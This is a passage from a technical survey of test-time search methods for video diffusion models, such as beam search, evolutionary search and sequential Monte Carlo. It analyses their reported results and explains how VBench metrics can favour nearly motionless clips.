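Zhao and colleagues' main result is a gain of 3.35 points at 2.13 times the computing time of a single clip. They report it as 3.35%, but it is a difference between two scores out of 100. The result combines the search with a switch to the DPM-Solver++ sampler, and the comparison doesn't include a single clip made with that sampler, so the two effects can't be separated. With the standard sampler, the search gained 1.94 points at 2.36 times the computing time.

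Almost half of the 3.35 points come from one of the benchmark's 18 sub-scores, multi-view consistency, which tests whether a scene keeps its shape as the camera moves. That sub-score rose from 35.28 to 67.85 with the new sampler, while LatSearch with the standard sampler scored 34.93. The 1.94-point gain is therefore the better estimate of the search's contribution.

That smaller gain is still larger than best-of-4's and takes less time. LatSearch also gained 1.03 points on the large Wan model, 3.01 on CogVideoX-2B and 2.08 on CogVideoX-5B. On the small Wan model, the gain shrank to 0.80 at a higher resolution. In a human study, 30 people compared 40 pairs of videos and preferred LatSearch to a single clip about 75% of the time, including for motion. The study didn't compare LatSearch with best-of-N.

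Cong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) faced a more extreme decoding problem in *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?* They worked with Cosmos, a family of world models, which predict how a scene will continue from its current frames. The version they used generates driving footage chunk by chunk, then converts the result into high-quality pixels with a separate diffusion decoder that takes about 137 seconds. Running this decoder after every chunk would take far longer than the rest of the search.

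SWIFT runs a beam search over video chunks, but draws the surviving branches at random, favouring high scores, instead of always keeping the top ones. It scores previews from a rougher decoder that takes about 0.015 seconds, and uses the slower decoder only for the final video. Scores from the two decoders followed the same trend. The verifier combines a rating of how attractive the frames look with a measure of consistency between them.

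Cong and colleagues compared SWIFT with best-of-N and with a greedy search that keeps only the best chunk each time. In the table, FVD measures the distance between collections of generated and real videos from the nuScenes driving dataset (lower is better). The last two columns are VideoScore ratings, which the search did not optimize.

| Method (4-billion-parameter Cosmos) | FVD | Visual quality | Temporal consistency |
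|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 637.08 | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Best-of-4 | 613.77 | 3.87 | 3.57 |
| Greedy, 4 samples | 614.00 | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| SWIFT, 4 samples | 612.68 | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Best-of-16 | 599.08 | 3.90 | 3.59 |
| Greedy, 16 samples | 616.89 | 3.89 | 3.58 |
| SWIFT, 16 samples | 590.34 | 3.92 | 3.64 |

With four samples, greedy search produced videos that VideoScore rated worse than those made with no search, even though FVD improved. SWIFT avoided this loss but gained nothing on VideoScore until the budget rose to 16, where its lead over best-of-16 was small. On a 5-billion-parameter Cosmos model that also takes a text prompt, however, greedy search with four samples raised all the VideoScore ratings.

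### Errors from early scoring

Greedy search on Cosmos shows a risk common to all these methods. They prune during generation by applying the verifier many times to unfinished videos, and they can't recover a branch once they drop it. Best-of-N applies the verifier once, to finished videos, and a mistake means the user gets a worse clip than the best one generated.

The previews that a verifier scores during denoising are also blurred, because each is an estimate of the clean video that averages over many possible videos. A dog that might be in any of several places by the fourth second appears as a smear across the sand, while a dog that is going to stand still appears fairly clear. A verifier that rewards sharp frames would therefore favour the still dog even more strongly in a preview than in a finished clip. This follows from how the estimate works, but the experiments with beam search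 and LatSearch did not test it directly.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often their latent judge agreed with the scores of the finished videos. The judge should pick whichever of two latents has the higher label, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Quality judged | Correct at step 10 | Correct at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| Motion quality | 71.0% | 73.1% |
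| Match to the prompt | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Motion was the hardest quality to judge at both points. Waiting another 20 steps helped only slightly, which suggests that much of the error comes from the judge rather than noise in the latent.

The accuracy may be lower during a real search, which has to rank candidates for a single prompt. The test set had about 1,000 videos, or roughly five per prompt, which yields only about 2,000 pairs with the same prompt at any one step. Zhao and colleagues report about 446,000 test pairs, so most of them must consist of videos made for different prompts. Those pairs are probably easier to rank, because some prompts are much harder for the generator than others.

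Small errors add up over many rounds. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of dropping the branch that would have produced the best video, and the errors are independent. That branch survives three rounds 86% of the time, ten rounds 60% of the time and 49 rounds only 8% of the time. Real searches do better because other branches may produce videos that are nearly as good, and beam search keeps creating new branches.

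LatSearch shows a similar pattern. Scoring at steps 10, 15 and 20 gained 1.94 points, but adding step 25 reduced the gain to 1.32, and adding step 30 reduced it to 0.44. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to accumulated uncertainty in the judge's training labels. However, scoring at only steps 10 and 15 gained 0.27, so the gain doesn't consistently fall as steps are added. Chance may also explain part of these differences.

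A single lenient cut seems fairly safe, as Saini and colleagues found when they dropped half of their drafts at step 20.

Wider beams, random draws and lookahead all reduce the damage from scattered mistakes, but they help much less when the verifier has a consistent bias. If it gives still clips higher scores, it will do so in every beam and at every step, so a search that calls it 49 times will repeat the bias at each call.

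Waiting for clearer previews has a drawback, because the contents of the clip may settle early. In *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning*, Jun, Ding and colleagues (2026) decoded the same latent at successive denoising steps and found that the planned motion was fixed after the first few. Later steps sharpened the picture but didn't change where things went. A search that branches late can therefore choose between textures and details, but it can't change the direction in which an object moves.

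*PreviewDiff* (Subramaniam, Katz and colleagues, 2026) faces the same trade-off between getting a clear preview and leaving time to change the result. Its search decodes a preview at a few checkpoints, and a vision-language model scores each one and describes what is wrong. The search then adds the correction to the prompt, mixes some noise back into the latent so that it can change, and continues generating. In tests on still images, early checkpoints gave better results than middle or late ones, even though the previews were less clear. A rough preview was enough to show that an object was missing while there was still time to add it.

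On LTX-Video, with prompts that describe a sequence of events, PreviewDiff scored 2.17 out of 4, compared with 1.54 for best-of-N and 2.12 for the Video-T1 search. Gemini both guided these searches and graded the results. With Qwen3-VL as the grader and a different set of prompts, the scores were 1.99, 1.41 and 1.95. PreviewDiff scored well above best-of-N with both graders, but only slightly above Video-T1.

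Subramaniam and colleagues also ran the search with the judge returning only a number, without written feedback. The score on the first set of prompts fell from 2.17 to 2.01, still well above best-of-N. Scoring and branching during generation therefore produced most of the improvement on these prompts, and the written corrections added the rest.

### Restarting from verified frames

Jun and colleagues conclude from the early settling of motion that a search should branch in the time of the video, not during denoising. Their method, Temporal Backtracking Search, is meant for videos that have to solve a problem, such as showing a route through a maze. It works as follows:

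1. Generate several complete videos from the same starting image.
2. Have the verifier find the first frame at which each one breaks a rule, for example by passing through a wall.
3. Keep the valid frames before that point, and give each saved opening a priority.
4. Take the opening with the highest priority, generate several new continuations, and check them in the same way.
5. Stop when a video solves the problem or the budget runs out.

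The restart point must fall on a boundary between latent positions, because each position in time covers four frames. If the first error is at frame F, the search keeps all the complete groups of four frames before it, which is 4 × ⌊(F − 1)/4⌋ frames. For an error at frame 38, it keeps 36 frames, or nine latent positions.

A standard joint model can't continue from an opening of arbitrary length, so Jun and colleagues fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter Wan model to do it. During training they added noise to all but the first few latent positions, gradually increasing the number left clean. They trained a separate add-on for each type of problem. A single frame doesn't show how things were moving, which is a weakness of the simpler approach of restarting an ordinary image-to-video model from the last valid frame. Restarting this way succeeded only once on 40 maze openings that the full method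 had already completed.

The table compares the method with best-of-N at a budget of 20 generated videos. The figures are the percentage of problems solved.

| Problem | Best-of-20 | Temporal Backtracking Search |
|---|---|---|
| 2D maze, hard | 60.0 | 81.0 |
| Sliding puzzle, hard | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| Sokoban, all levels | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Keys and doors, longer than in training | 0.7 | 22.7 |

The gain was greatest on long problems. In 73% of the failed best-of-N maze videos, the first mistake came in the opening fifth of the route, so each new attempt had to get past the same difficult stretch. On the longest keys-and-doors problems, all 68 solutions came from restarted videos. Jun and colleagues chose the best balance between new starts and restarts for each type of problem after seeing the results, which gives their method some advantage.

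This search avoids blurred previews because the verifier checks finished frames, and in the puzzles it also applies exact rules. Jun and colleagues tested a navigation task with a deliberately corrupted reference path and found that the search's advantage over best-of-N shrank as the errors grew. With an average error of about 0.7 metres and a budget of three videos, the advantage had almost vanished, though the search never did worse than best-of-N.

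The generator also has to produce a usable opening. In a simulated robot task, restarting raised the success rate from 49% to 53% with five videos. When the scenes had unfamiliar colours and clutter, the robot rarely reached its target. Restarting then raised the success rate only from 15% to 16% at a budget of three videos.

Even a perfect check of the frames so far can miss a problem that lies ahead. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, a player can legally push a box into a corner and make the level unsolvable. Every frame up to that point is valid, so a verifier that checks only for broken rules will keep the opening and use the remaining compute on continuations that can't succeed. Adding a check for such dead ends raised the success rate by 4 to 10 percentage points. That check is harder to build for an ordinary prompt, which has no explicit rules. In a video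 of a dog running across a beach, the opening frames may look flawless even though the dog is already at the edge of the picture and has no room left to run.

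## Evolutionary search and sequential Monte Carlo

Like beam search, evolutionary search and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) carry a population of candidates through denoising. Evolutionary search makes altered copies of its best candidates and tries those, while SMC copies and drops candidates at random, with probabilities chosen so that the surviving videos follow a particular distribution. The parameter λ in that distribution controls how far the search may move from what the model would normally generate.

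### How EvoSearch works

He and colleagues started from a pattern in image generation. They mapped noises and half-finished latents from two image models in two dimensions and coloured each point by the ImageReward score of its finished picture. Neighbouring latents tended to have similar scores, which suggests that the surroundings of a good latent are worth searching. Their method, EvoSearch, works as follows:

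1. Draw a set of random starting noises, denoise each one completely, and score the finished videos. Save the latents at a few chosen steps along the way.
2. Keep a few of the top-scoring noises unchanged.
3. Fill the other places by tournament. The program picks a small group at random, makes its best member a parent, and repeats.
4. Mutate the parents by adding noise, denoise the results completely, and score them.
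5. Move to the next chosen step and do the same with the latents saved there.

The tournament preserves variety, because a middling candidate can become a parent if its group happens to contain nothing better.

The mutation in step 4 depends on the stage. For a starting noise, it is

child = √(1 − β²)·parent + β·(fresh noise)

The two squared coefficients add up to 1, so the child has the same variance as ordinary starting noise, which the model expects. With β = 0.3, the value used for the image models, the child has a correlation of 0.95 with its parent. A half-finished latent already contains part of a video, and shrinking it would damage that content. The program therefore adds noise without rescaling:

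child = parent + σₜ·(fresh noise)

where σₜ is the amount of randomness that the sampler itself uses at that step.

The evolution schedule is the list of chosen steps, and it determines how much computation the search needs. In one image experiment with 50 denoising steps, He and colleagues used 60 starting noises, 40 mutated noises and 50 mutated latents that had 40 steps left. That makes 60 × 50 + 40 × 50 + 50 × 40 = 7,000 steps, enough to generate 140 complete images. Mutating the latents with only 10 steps left would have cut the last term from 2,000 to 500. In video, such late changes may affect only texture, since Jun and colleagues found that the planned motion settles in the first few steps. In the image tests, the number of starting noises mattered more than the spacing of the schedule.

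EvoSearch scores only finished videos, so it avoids the errors of the clean-video estimate. But its sampler is random, and it scores each latent by just one of the many videos that latent could produce. A mediocre latent that happens to produce a high-scoring video can therefore become a parent.

### EvoSearch on video

The video experiments used the small Wan model and the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo to generate 33-frame clips. The verifier was VideoReward, a vision-language model that rates visual quality, motion quality and how well the clip matches the prompt. He et al. compared EvoSearch with best-of-N and with particle sampling, a form of SMC.

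EvoSearch's VideoReward score was 32.8% better than best-of-N's on Wan and 23.6% better on HunyuanVideo. These percentages are hard to interpret, because VideoReward scores can be negative and a percentage needs a meaningful zero. The held-out scores, from VBench and VBench-2.0, are more informative:

| Generator and method | Composition | Physics | Human figures | Aesthetics | Long prompts | Attribute change | Average |
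|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B, single clip | 38.08 | 64.44 | 82.98 | 64.01 | 16.83 | 13.18 | 46.59 |
| Best-of-N | 44.71 | 56.10 | 87.58 | 64.84 | 13.67 | 15.38 | 47.04 |
| Particle sampling | 39.43 | 56.41 | 86.13 | 64.54 | 12.67 | 13.18 | 45.39 |
| EvoSearch | 51.57 | 57.50 | 86.84 | 64.35 | 15.51 | 16.48 | 48.71 |
| HunyuanVideo, single clip | 47.89 | 56.10 | 90.28 | 66.31 | 16.11 | 8.79 | 47.58 |
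| Best-of-N | 50.53 | 47.62 | 91.31 | 66.28 | 12.84 | 6.59 | 45.86 |
| Particle sampling | 36.67 | 54.29 | 93.17 | 65.55 | 11.00 | 6.59 | 44.55 |
| EvoSearch | 51.37 | 61.54 | 94.63 | 66.75 | 14.92 | 7.69 | 49.48 |

The column that He and colleagues call "dynamic" measures whether a colour, size or material changes as the prompt asks, such as hair turning from black to blonde. It doesn't measure how much a clip moves.

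EvoSearch had the best held-out average on both models, while particle sampling lowered the average on both and best-of-N lowered it on HunyuanVideo. Lowering the held-out average while optimizing VideoReward looks like verifier hacking, although some of these scores may rest on few clips. The attribute-change scores all fit whole numbers of successes out of 91, and if that is how they were calculated, Wan's rise from 13.18 to 16.48 is three extra successes.

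EvoSearch's gain on Wan comes entirely from the composition metric, which tests impossible combinations of things. Without that metric, EvoSearch averages 48.14 and generating a single clip averages 48.29. On HunyuanVideo, EvoSearch still scores higher without it, at 49.11 against 47.52. Human annotators also compared the methods on 200 prompts, and EvoSearch had higher win rates than the other methods for visual quality, motion quality, match to the prompt and overall quality, so its advantage isn't limited to the verifier's scores.

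The evidence is weaker for the claim that search lets the small Wan model outperform the 14-billion-parameter one. With EvoSearch, the small model used five times its usual computation, which took as long as generating a single clip with the large model. Over 625 prompts, the small model with search averaged a VideoReward score of −0.15, compared with −1.24 for the large model without it. But EvoSearch had selected the small model's clips for their VideoReward scores, which biases the comparison in that model's favour, and the only other evidence is a set of example clips.

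He and colleagues also argue that EvoSearch resists verifier hacking because it preserves variety. Their evidence comes from images. With 100 times the usual compute, EvoSearch's images for ten prompts had a diversity score of 1.34, compared with 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for best-of-N. When CLIPScore was the verifier, EvoSearch's aesthetic rating also fell less than particle sampling's. However, as with wider beams, variety does little against a consistent bias in the verifier.

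### The distribution that SMC aims for

SMC starts from a target distribution. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, set out a general version called Feynman-Kac steering. If p(x) is the probability that the model generates video x for a given prompt, and r(x) is the verifier's score, the target is

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) / Z

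where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A video that scores one point higher than another has its relative probability multiplied by exp(λ).

The formula comes from a trade-off. Suppose the aim is a distribution q with a high average score that also stays close to the model's own. A standard measure of the distance is KL(q‖p), which is zero only when q and p are identical. The quantity to maximize is then λ·(average score under q) − KL(q‖p). Substituting the definition of p* gives

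λ·E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖p*)

Since log Z doesn't depend on q, the right side is largest when q equals p*. The target is therefore the best compromise between a high score and closeness to the model, with λ setting their relative weight.

At λ = 0, the target is the model's own distribution, and as λ grows, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring videos. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) shows this in a toy problem, where very weak steering left the distribution unchanged and stronger steering moved progressively more of it towards the high-reward region.

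### Intermediate weights and resampling

Nobody can sample from p* directly, because computing Z would require summing over every possible video. One approximation is to generate k complete clips and pick one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·r). This is a softened version of best-of-N, and it wastes as much compute because it also discards all but one clip.

SMC applies the factor exp(λ·r) gradually during denoising. Let r̂ₜ be the verifier's score for the clean-video estimate at step t, with the steps counting down to 0. In the simplest scheme, the weight of a candidate, which SMC calls a particle, is

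Gₜ = exp(λ·(r̂ₜ − r̂ₜ₊₁))

so a particle gains weight when its preview improves. Over the whole trajectory, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and if the score before the first step counts as zero, the product of all the weights is exp(λ·r(x)), as the target requires. These weights assume that the program moves each particle with the model's ordinary random sampler. If it uses a different one, it has to multiply each weight by a correction for the difference.

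One round of SMC has four steps:

1. Move every particle forward through some denoising steps.
2. Score the previews and compute the weights.
3. Divide each weight by their sum, which turns the weights into probabilities.
4. Draw k particles with those probabilities, allowing repeats. Particles with high weights get several copies, and others disappear.

The copies then diverge because each receives different fresh noise, so SMC, like beam search, needs a sampler with some randomness. In *GLASS Flows*, Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that random samplers are less efficient than deterministic ones, which is a disadvantage for a method meant to make better use of computing. Their method draws random transitions with a deterministic solver, and it improved Feynman-Kac steering on text-to-image models.

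Singhal and colleagues also tried weighting each particle by its best preview score so far, with a correction at the end that keeps the overall product the same. On four image models, this followed prompts better than the difference scheme but produced less variety. The difference scheme has a flaw when the verifier has a maximum score, because a particle that reaches the maximum early can't gain any more weight.

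### An example with four particles

Suppose four particles have rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their weights are exp(0), exp(λ), exp(λ) and exp(2λ), which give these probabilities on each draw:

| λ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 53.4% | 2.7 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 1.03 |

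The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, a standard estimate of the effective number of particles. At λ = 1, the best particle gets about two of the four places on average and has a 5% chance of getting none. At λ = 5, it has a 95% chance of getting all four, which is nearly the same as always keeping the maximum, as the greedy search described earlier does at every step.

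The effect of λ depends on the verifier's scale. Singhal and colleagues mostly used λ = 10 with ImageReward, whose scores they report as ranging from −2 to 2. At that setting, a particle that scores half a point higher than another gets 148 times the weight.

### What λ does to verifier hacking

Return to the dog on the beach, with one seed in ten giving a nearly still clip. Suppose that the verifier overrates still clips by one point and scores all the others equally. The share of still clips in the target is then

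0.1·exp(λ) / (0.1·exp(λ) + 0.9)

or 23% at λ = 1 and 94% at λ = 5. With best-of-N the share is 97% at 32 candidates and keeps rising towards 100%. The SMC target doesn't change with the number of particles. More particles only make the sample follow it more closely, so at λ = 1 the damage stops at 23% however large the budget. A finite λ therefore limits verifier hacking, but doesn't prevent it.

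A large λ weakens that protection, as the 94% figure shows, and so does a small number of particles, though in a different way. Singhal and colleagues cite a proof that the sample converges to the target as the number of particles approaches infinity. The toy problem described above used 100,000 particles per distribution, whereas video searches often use two to four. With so few, copies of one particle with an overrated preview can replace all the others.

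Choosing the final video by score can also undo the protection. In their main comparisons, Singhal and colleagues return the highest-scoring particle, which adds best-of-k selection on top of the tilted distribution. The program would have to return a random particle to keep the 23% limit.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the ideal guide for a half-finished latent is the average of exp(λ·r) over all the videos it could become. The verifier's score for one blurred preview is a rough substitute for that average. Later weights can correct a wrong score, but only for particles still in the population.

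Kim, Kim and Park designed a method to reduce this error in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (2025). According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), which reimplements it, the method multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished sample, so early previews carry little weight. It also uses the verifier's gradient to steer each denoising step. The video methods described below keep their λ fixed, so their results don't test this remedy.

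SMC can also find a verifier's errors more efficiently than best-of-N. In a red-teaming test on text, Singhal and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the verifier for a model that produced toxic text 0.3% of the time. Best-of-8 raised the rate to 3.7%, while SMC with eight particles raised it to 53.4%. A second classifier that the search didn't use measured rates of 1.9%, 10.8% and 48.3%. The researchers wanted the rare property in this test, but if a video verifier gave high scores to a rare fault, SMC could spread that fault just as quickly.

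### Particle collapse

When one particle has nearly all the weight, resampling fills the population with its copies. Wang and colleagues trace this to SMC using the verifier only to reweight particles after the model has moved them. If high-scoring videos are rare, most particles will be in low-scoring regions by then, so a good approximation needs a very large population. For text diffusion models, *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) identifies this as the typical weakness of basic SMC, and overoptimism as that of best-of-N.

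Singhal and colleagues measured how λ affects variety in images. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles and ImageReward as the verifier. The last column shows how much the four images differ.

| Method | Average ImageReward | Best ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent pictures | 0.372 | 0.888 | 0.318 |
| SMC, λ = 1 | 0.579 | 0.826 | 0.164 |
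| SMC, λ = 10 | 0.891 | 1.006 | 0.087 |

At λ = 1, the average picture improved, but the best of the four scored lower than the best of four independent ones. The same happened with Stable Diffusion 1.4. So a user who wants one high-scoring picture has little reason to choose a low λ, even though it protects better against hacking. At λ = 10, SMC also beat best-of-4 on GenEval, a held-out test of prompt-following, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points across four image models.

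Resampling less often slows the collapse. Singhal and colleagues resampled at only five of 100 steps in their main image tests. Another approach is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, since copying gains little when the weights are nearly equal. Singhal and colleagues state the opposite rule, skipping resampling when the effective sample size is low, and say this encourages variety.

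### SMC for scenes and camera paths

*SteerX* (Park, Go and colleagues, 2025) applies Feynman-Kac steering to videos that a second program turns into 3D scenes. For scenes with moving objects, its verifier masks out the objects, places the background from half of the frames in a 3D reconstruction, and checks how well it matches the background in the other frames. A high score means that the background fits together as one consistent 3D space, so a motionless clip should score well easily.

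They used λ = 10 and up to four particles, resampled at only two denoising steps for these scenes, and returned the highest-scoring result. The average scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and a lead of 0.03 multiplies a particle's weight by only 1.35. The same λ therefore favors high-scoring particles much less strongly here than with ImageReward.

The table shows results for CogVideoX with 355 starting images. Dynamic degree is the VBench score for the share of clips with clear motion.

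| Method | Verifier score | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip | 0.880 | 0.158 | 0.945 | 0.592 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.901 | 0.143 | 0.944 | 0.594 |
| SteerX, 4 particles | 0.909 | 0.170 | 0.957 | 0.596 |

Best-of-4 selected slightly fewer moving clips, as expected, since still scenes can satisfy the verifier. SteerX reached a higher verifier score and selected slightly more. With one clip per starting image, the three figures would correspond to about 56, 51 and 60 moving clips, so the differences could be due to chance. The figures do show that a higher score from this verifier doesn't have to mean less motion.

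The timing of the resampling mattered more. On HunyuanVideo, SteerX scored 0.964 on the verifier when it resampled early in denoising but only 0.931, the same as best-of-4, when it resampled late. Park and colleagues explain that the camera's path is largely fixed in the early steps. The previews are also least reliable in those steps. Park and colleagues' bound on how far the sample can stray from the target includes the preview error multiplied by λ, so the same error can do more harm when steering is stronger.

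*PartiCam* (Ouasfi, Li et al., 2026) uses SMC to make a video follow a prescribed camera path from a given photo or clip. It selects between two particles using an aesthetic score. Within each particle, it also adds some noise and denoises again to produce two variants, then picks one at random, with a higher probability for the variant whose estimated camera path is closer to the prescribed one. The search runs only between steps 8 and 40 of 100.

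They measured the finished camera paths with a different estimator from the one used in the search, which gives a partly independent check. On nine clips of moving scenes, with CogVideoX as the generator, the path error fell from 0.981 to 0.807 and FID from 41.08 to 31.86. When they added the method to TrajectoryCrafter, a model already trained for camera control, the path error fell from 0.767 to 0.712 and FID barely changed.

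A separate test on static scenes shows how much each part contributed:

| Method | Path error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.56 | 133.96 |
| SMC alone, 4 particles | 1.03 | 135.84 |
| Adding noise and denoising again, no verifier | 1.09 | 117.07 |
| Adding noise and choosing between 2 variants | 0.76 | 114.15 |
| Full method | 0.37 | 103.82 |

SMC alone reduced the path error by a third but slightly worsened FID. Adding noise and denoising again, with no verifier or selection, reduced the path error almost as much and achieved more than half of the full method's improvement in FID, although the results varied widely between scenes.

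## VBench metrics and why a nearly still video can score well

The harm a search does depends on what its verifier overrates. Several video searches use verifiers built from parts of VBench, which Huang and colleagues designed to compare generators. VBench divides video quality into 16 dimensions and tests each on its own list of roughly 100 prompts. Seven dimensions make up the quality score, and the other nine make up the semantic score.

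### The formulas

Subject consistency measures whether the dog in the last frame still looks like the dog in the first. The program passes each of the clip's T frames through DINO, an image network whose output is sensitive to differences between individuals of the same kind. If dₜ is the output for frame t, scaled to length 1, then

subject consistency = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ½·(d₁·dₜ + dₜ₋₁·dₜ), with t running from 2 to T

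Each dot product is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two outputs are the same. The formula compares every frame with the first frame and with the one just before it.

Background consistency uses the same formula as subject consistency, but with outputs from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Despite their names, neither metric separates the subject from the background, because both networks take in the whole frame. The test prompts also differ, describing moving animals and vehicles for subject consistency and scenes for background consistency. A dog that turns round or runs towards the camera can lower both scores even if it is drawn perfectly.

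For temporal flickering, the program computes D, the average absolute difference between the pixel values of successive frames on a scale from 0 to 255. Then

flickering score = (255 − D)/255

and a higher score means less flicker. The formula responds to any change in a pixel, wanted or not. If a running dog changes 5% of the pixels by 50 levels each from one frame to the next, D is 2.5 and the score is 0.990. If the camera pans and every pixel changes by 10 levels, the score is 0.961.

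To measure motion smoothness, VBench removes every second frame, fills the gaps with a frame-interpolation network, and calculates the average pixel error against the removed frames. It converts that error into a score with the formula just given. Interpolation relies on things moving in a simple way over a few frames, so jerky motion produces large errors.

The two frame-quality scores are averages over frames. Aesthetic quality comes from a predictor that rates each frame from 0 to 10 for layout, colour and general appeal. Imaging quality comes from MUSIQ, a network that checks for blur, noise and over-exposure.

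Only dynamic degree rewards motion. RAFT, another network, estimates optical flow, which is how far the content of each pixel moves between frames. The program averages the largest 5% of these movements so that a small moving object still counts, then uses the average to classify the clip as moving or static. A generator's dynamic degree is the share of its clips classified as moving.

VBench's broadest semantic measure is overall consistency, which uses ViCLIP, a network trained on videos and their captions, to score how closely the whole clip matches the prompt. This score can in principle reflect motion, but six of the nine semantic dimensions are measured frame by frame. "Multiple objects", for instance, is the share of frames in which a detector finds every object named in the prompt, so one correct frame repeated for five seconds gets a perfect score.

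### Every moving clip has a frozen rival

Suppose all T frames of a clip are identical. Then d₁, dₜ₋₁ and dₜ are the same vector, so both dot products and their average equal 1. Background consistency is also 1. Successive frames don't differ, so D is 0 and the flickering score is 1. An interpolation network that receives the same picture twice should return that picture, so motion smoothness should be at or very near its maximum.

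If a verifier adds up the two frame-quality scores (aesthetic and imaging) and the four consistency scores (subject, background, flickering and smoothness) with positive weights, then for any moving clip there is a frozen clip that scores at least as high. It can be made by repeating the frame with the highest combined aesthetic and imaging score for the length of the clip. That frame scores at least as high as the average frame, and repeating it raises all four consistency scores to their maximum. Generators rarely produce a perfectly frozen clip, but the verifier still favours whichever candidate comes closest.

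Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because some models made static clips even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal scores. Among the first four models they compared, VideoCrafter had the highest dynamic degree (89.7%) and the lowest score on all four consistency terms. CogVideo had the lowest dynamic degree (42.2%) and the highest subject consistency and smoothness, although its frames had the lowest aesthetic and imaging scores of the four.

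### From raw scores to the leaderboard total

The raw scores have very different ranges, so the leaderboard rescales them before adding them up. AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, the documentation of a testing toolkit that follows the official script, gives the first step as

scaled score = (raw score − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

with a fixed minimum and maximum for each dimension. For the quality dimensions, Huang and colleagues estimated most of the maximums from the best-scoring real videos and most of the minimums from real frames spliced together to score badly. Subject consistency runs from 0.1462 to 1, flickering from 0.6293 to 1, and smoothness from 0.706 to 0.9975. The narrow ranges have a large effect. A loss of 0.01 in raw smoothness costs 0.034 after scaling, while the same loss in subject consistency costs 0.012. A researcher who simply adds up raw scores therefore gets a different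 verifier from the leaderboard's.

Dynamic degree has a weight of 0.5, and every other quality dimension has a weight of 1. The quality score is the sum of the other six scaled scores plus half the scaled dynamic degree, divided by 6.5. Since the quality score counts four times as much as the semantic score, dynamic degree has about 6% of the total weight, compared with 49% for the four consistency terms together.

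### A frozen dog, a swaying dog and a running dog

This example uses invented raw scores for three clips generated from the prompt "a dog runs across a beach". In the first clip, nothing moves. In the second, the dog sways on the spot just enough to pass the motion test, and in the third, it runs.

| Score | Frozen | Swaying | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.930 |
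| Background consistency | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Flickering | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| Smoothness | 0.9975 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Imaging quality | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Dynamic degree | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality score without dynamic degree | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.824 |
| Quality score with dynamic degree | 0.818 | 0.886 | 0.837 |

The last two rows use the official scaling and weights. Without dynamic degree, the frozen clip scores highest and the running dog lowest. With it, the running dog scores above the frozen clip, but only by 0.019, because dynamic degree has half weight and adds barely more than the running dog loses on the other metrics by moving. The swaying dog scores well above both.

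The swaying dog wins because the motion test is pass or fail. Once a clip passes, more movement doesn't raise its motion score but still lowers its scores on the other terms, so the best-scoring clip moves just enough to pass. The test also averages only the largest 5% of movements, which makes it easier to pass with little movement. In a frame of 480 by 832 pixels, that is about 20,000 pixels, or a patch roughly 140 pixels square, so a fast-wagging tail may be enough.

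### Scoring generators and searching over clips

The leaderboard partly limits these faults. Its total score covers more than 900 prompts, and dynamic degree uses the same prompts as subject consistency, all of which describe something moving. A generator that made nearly still videos would gain on subject consistency but lose on dynamic degree.

Huang and colleagues test flickering only on prompts that ask for a static scene, and they use optical flow to discard any clip that moves anyway. In the remaining clips, pixel change is a fair sign of flicker. They also checked that excluding moving videos loses little. Human rankings of the four models for flicker were almost the same on static, slightly moving and clearly moving clips, with correlations of around 99%.

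A search usually uses the formula without these precautions. If the prompt is the running dog and the verifier includes the flickering score, the search directly rewards a lack of movement. The official code has a mode for scoring a user's own videos. In the July 2024 instructions from Huang and colleagues, that mode covers subject and background consistency, smoothness, dynamic degree and the two frame-quality scores, but not flickering.

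Adding dynamic degree to the verifier helps less in a search than on the leaderboard. If each candidate has a 40% chance of passing the motion test, at least one of eight candidates will pass 98% of the time. The motion term doesn't distinguish between clips that pass, so the search uses the remaining terms and picks the stillest of them. On prompts that call for stillness, such as a portrait or a lake at dawn, the motion term pushes the search towards unwanted movement.

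The evidence that VBench agrees with people also concerns generators. Huang and colleagues showed annotators pairs of clips made by different models from the same prompt, and asked about one dimension at a time. The four models' win rates according to the annotators closely matched their win rates according to VBench. But an annotator who is asked only which dog looks more consistent may rightly choose the motionless one, even if they would rather watch the other. Ranking four quite different models correctly also doesn't establish that a score can rank eight clips from a single model, where the differences are smaller.

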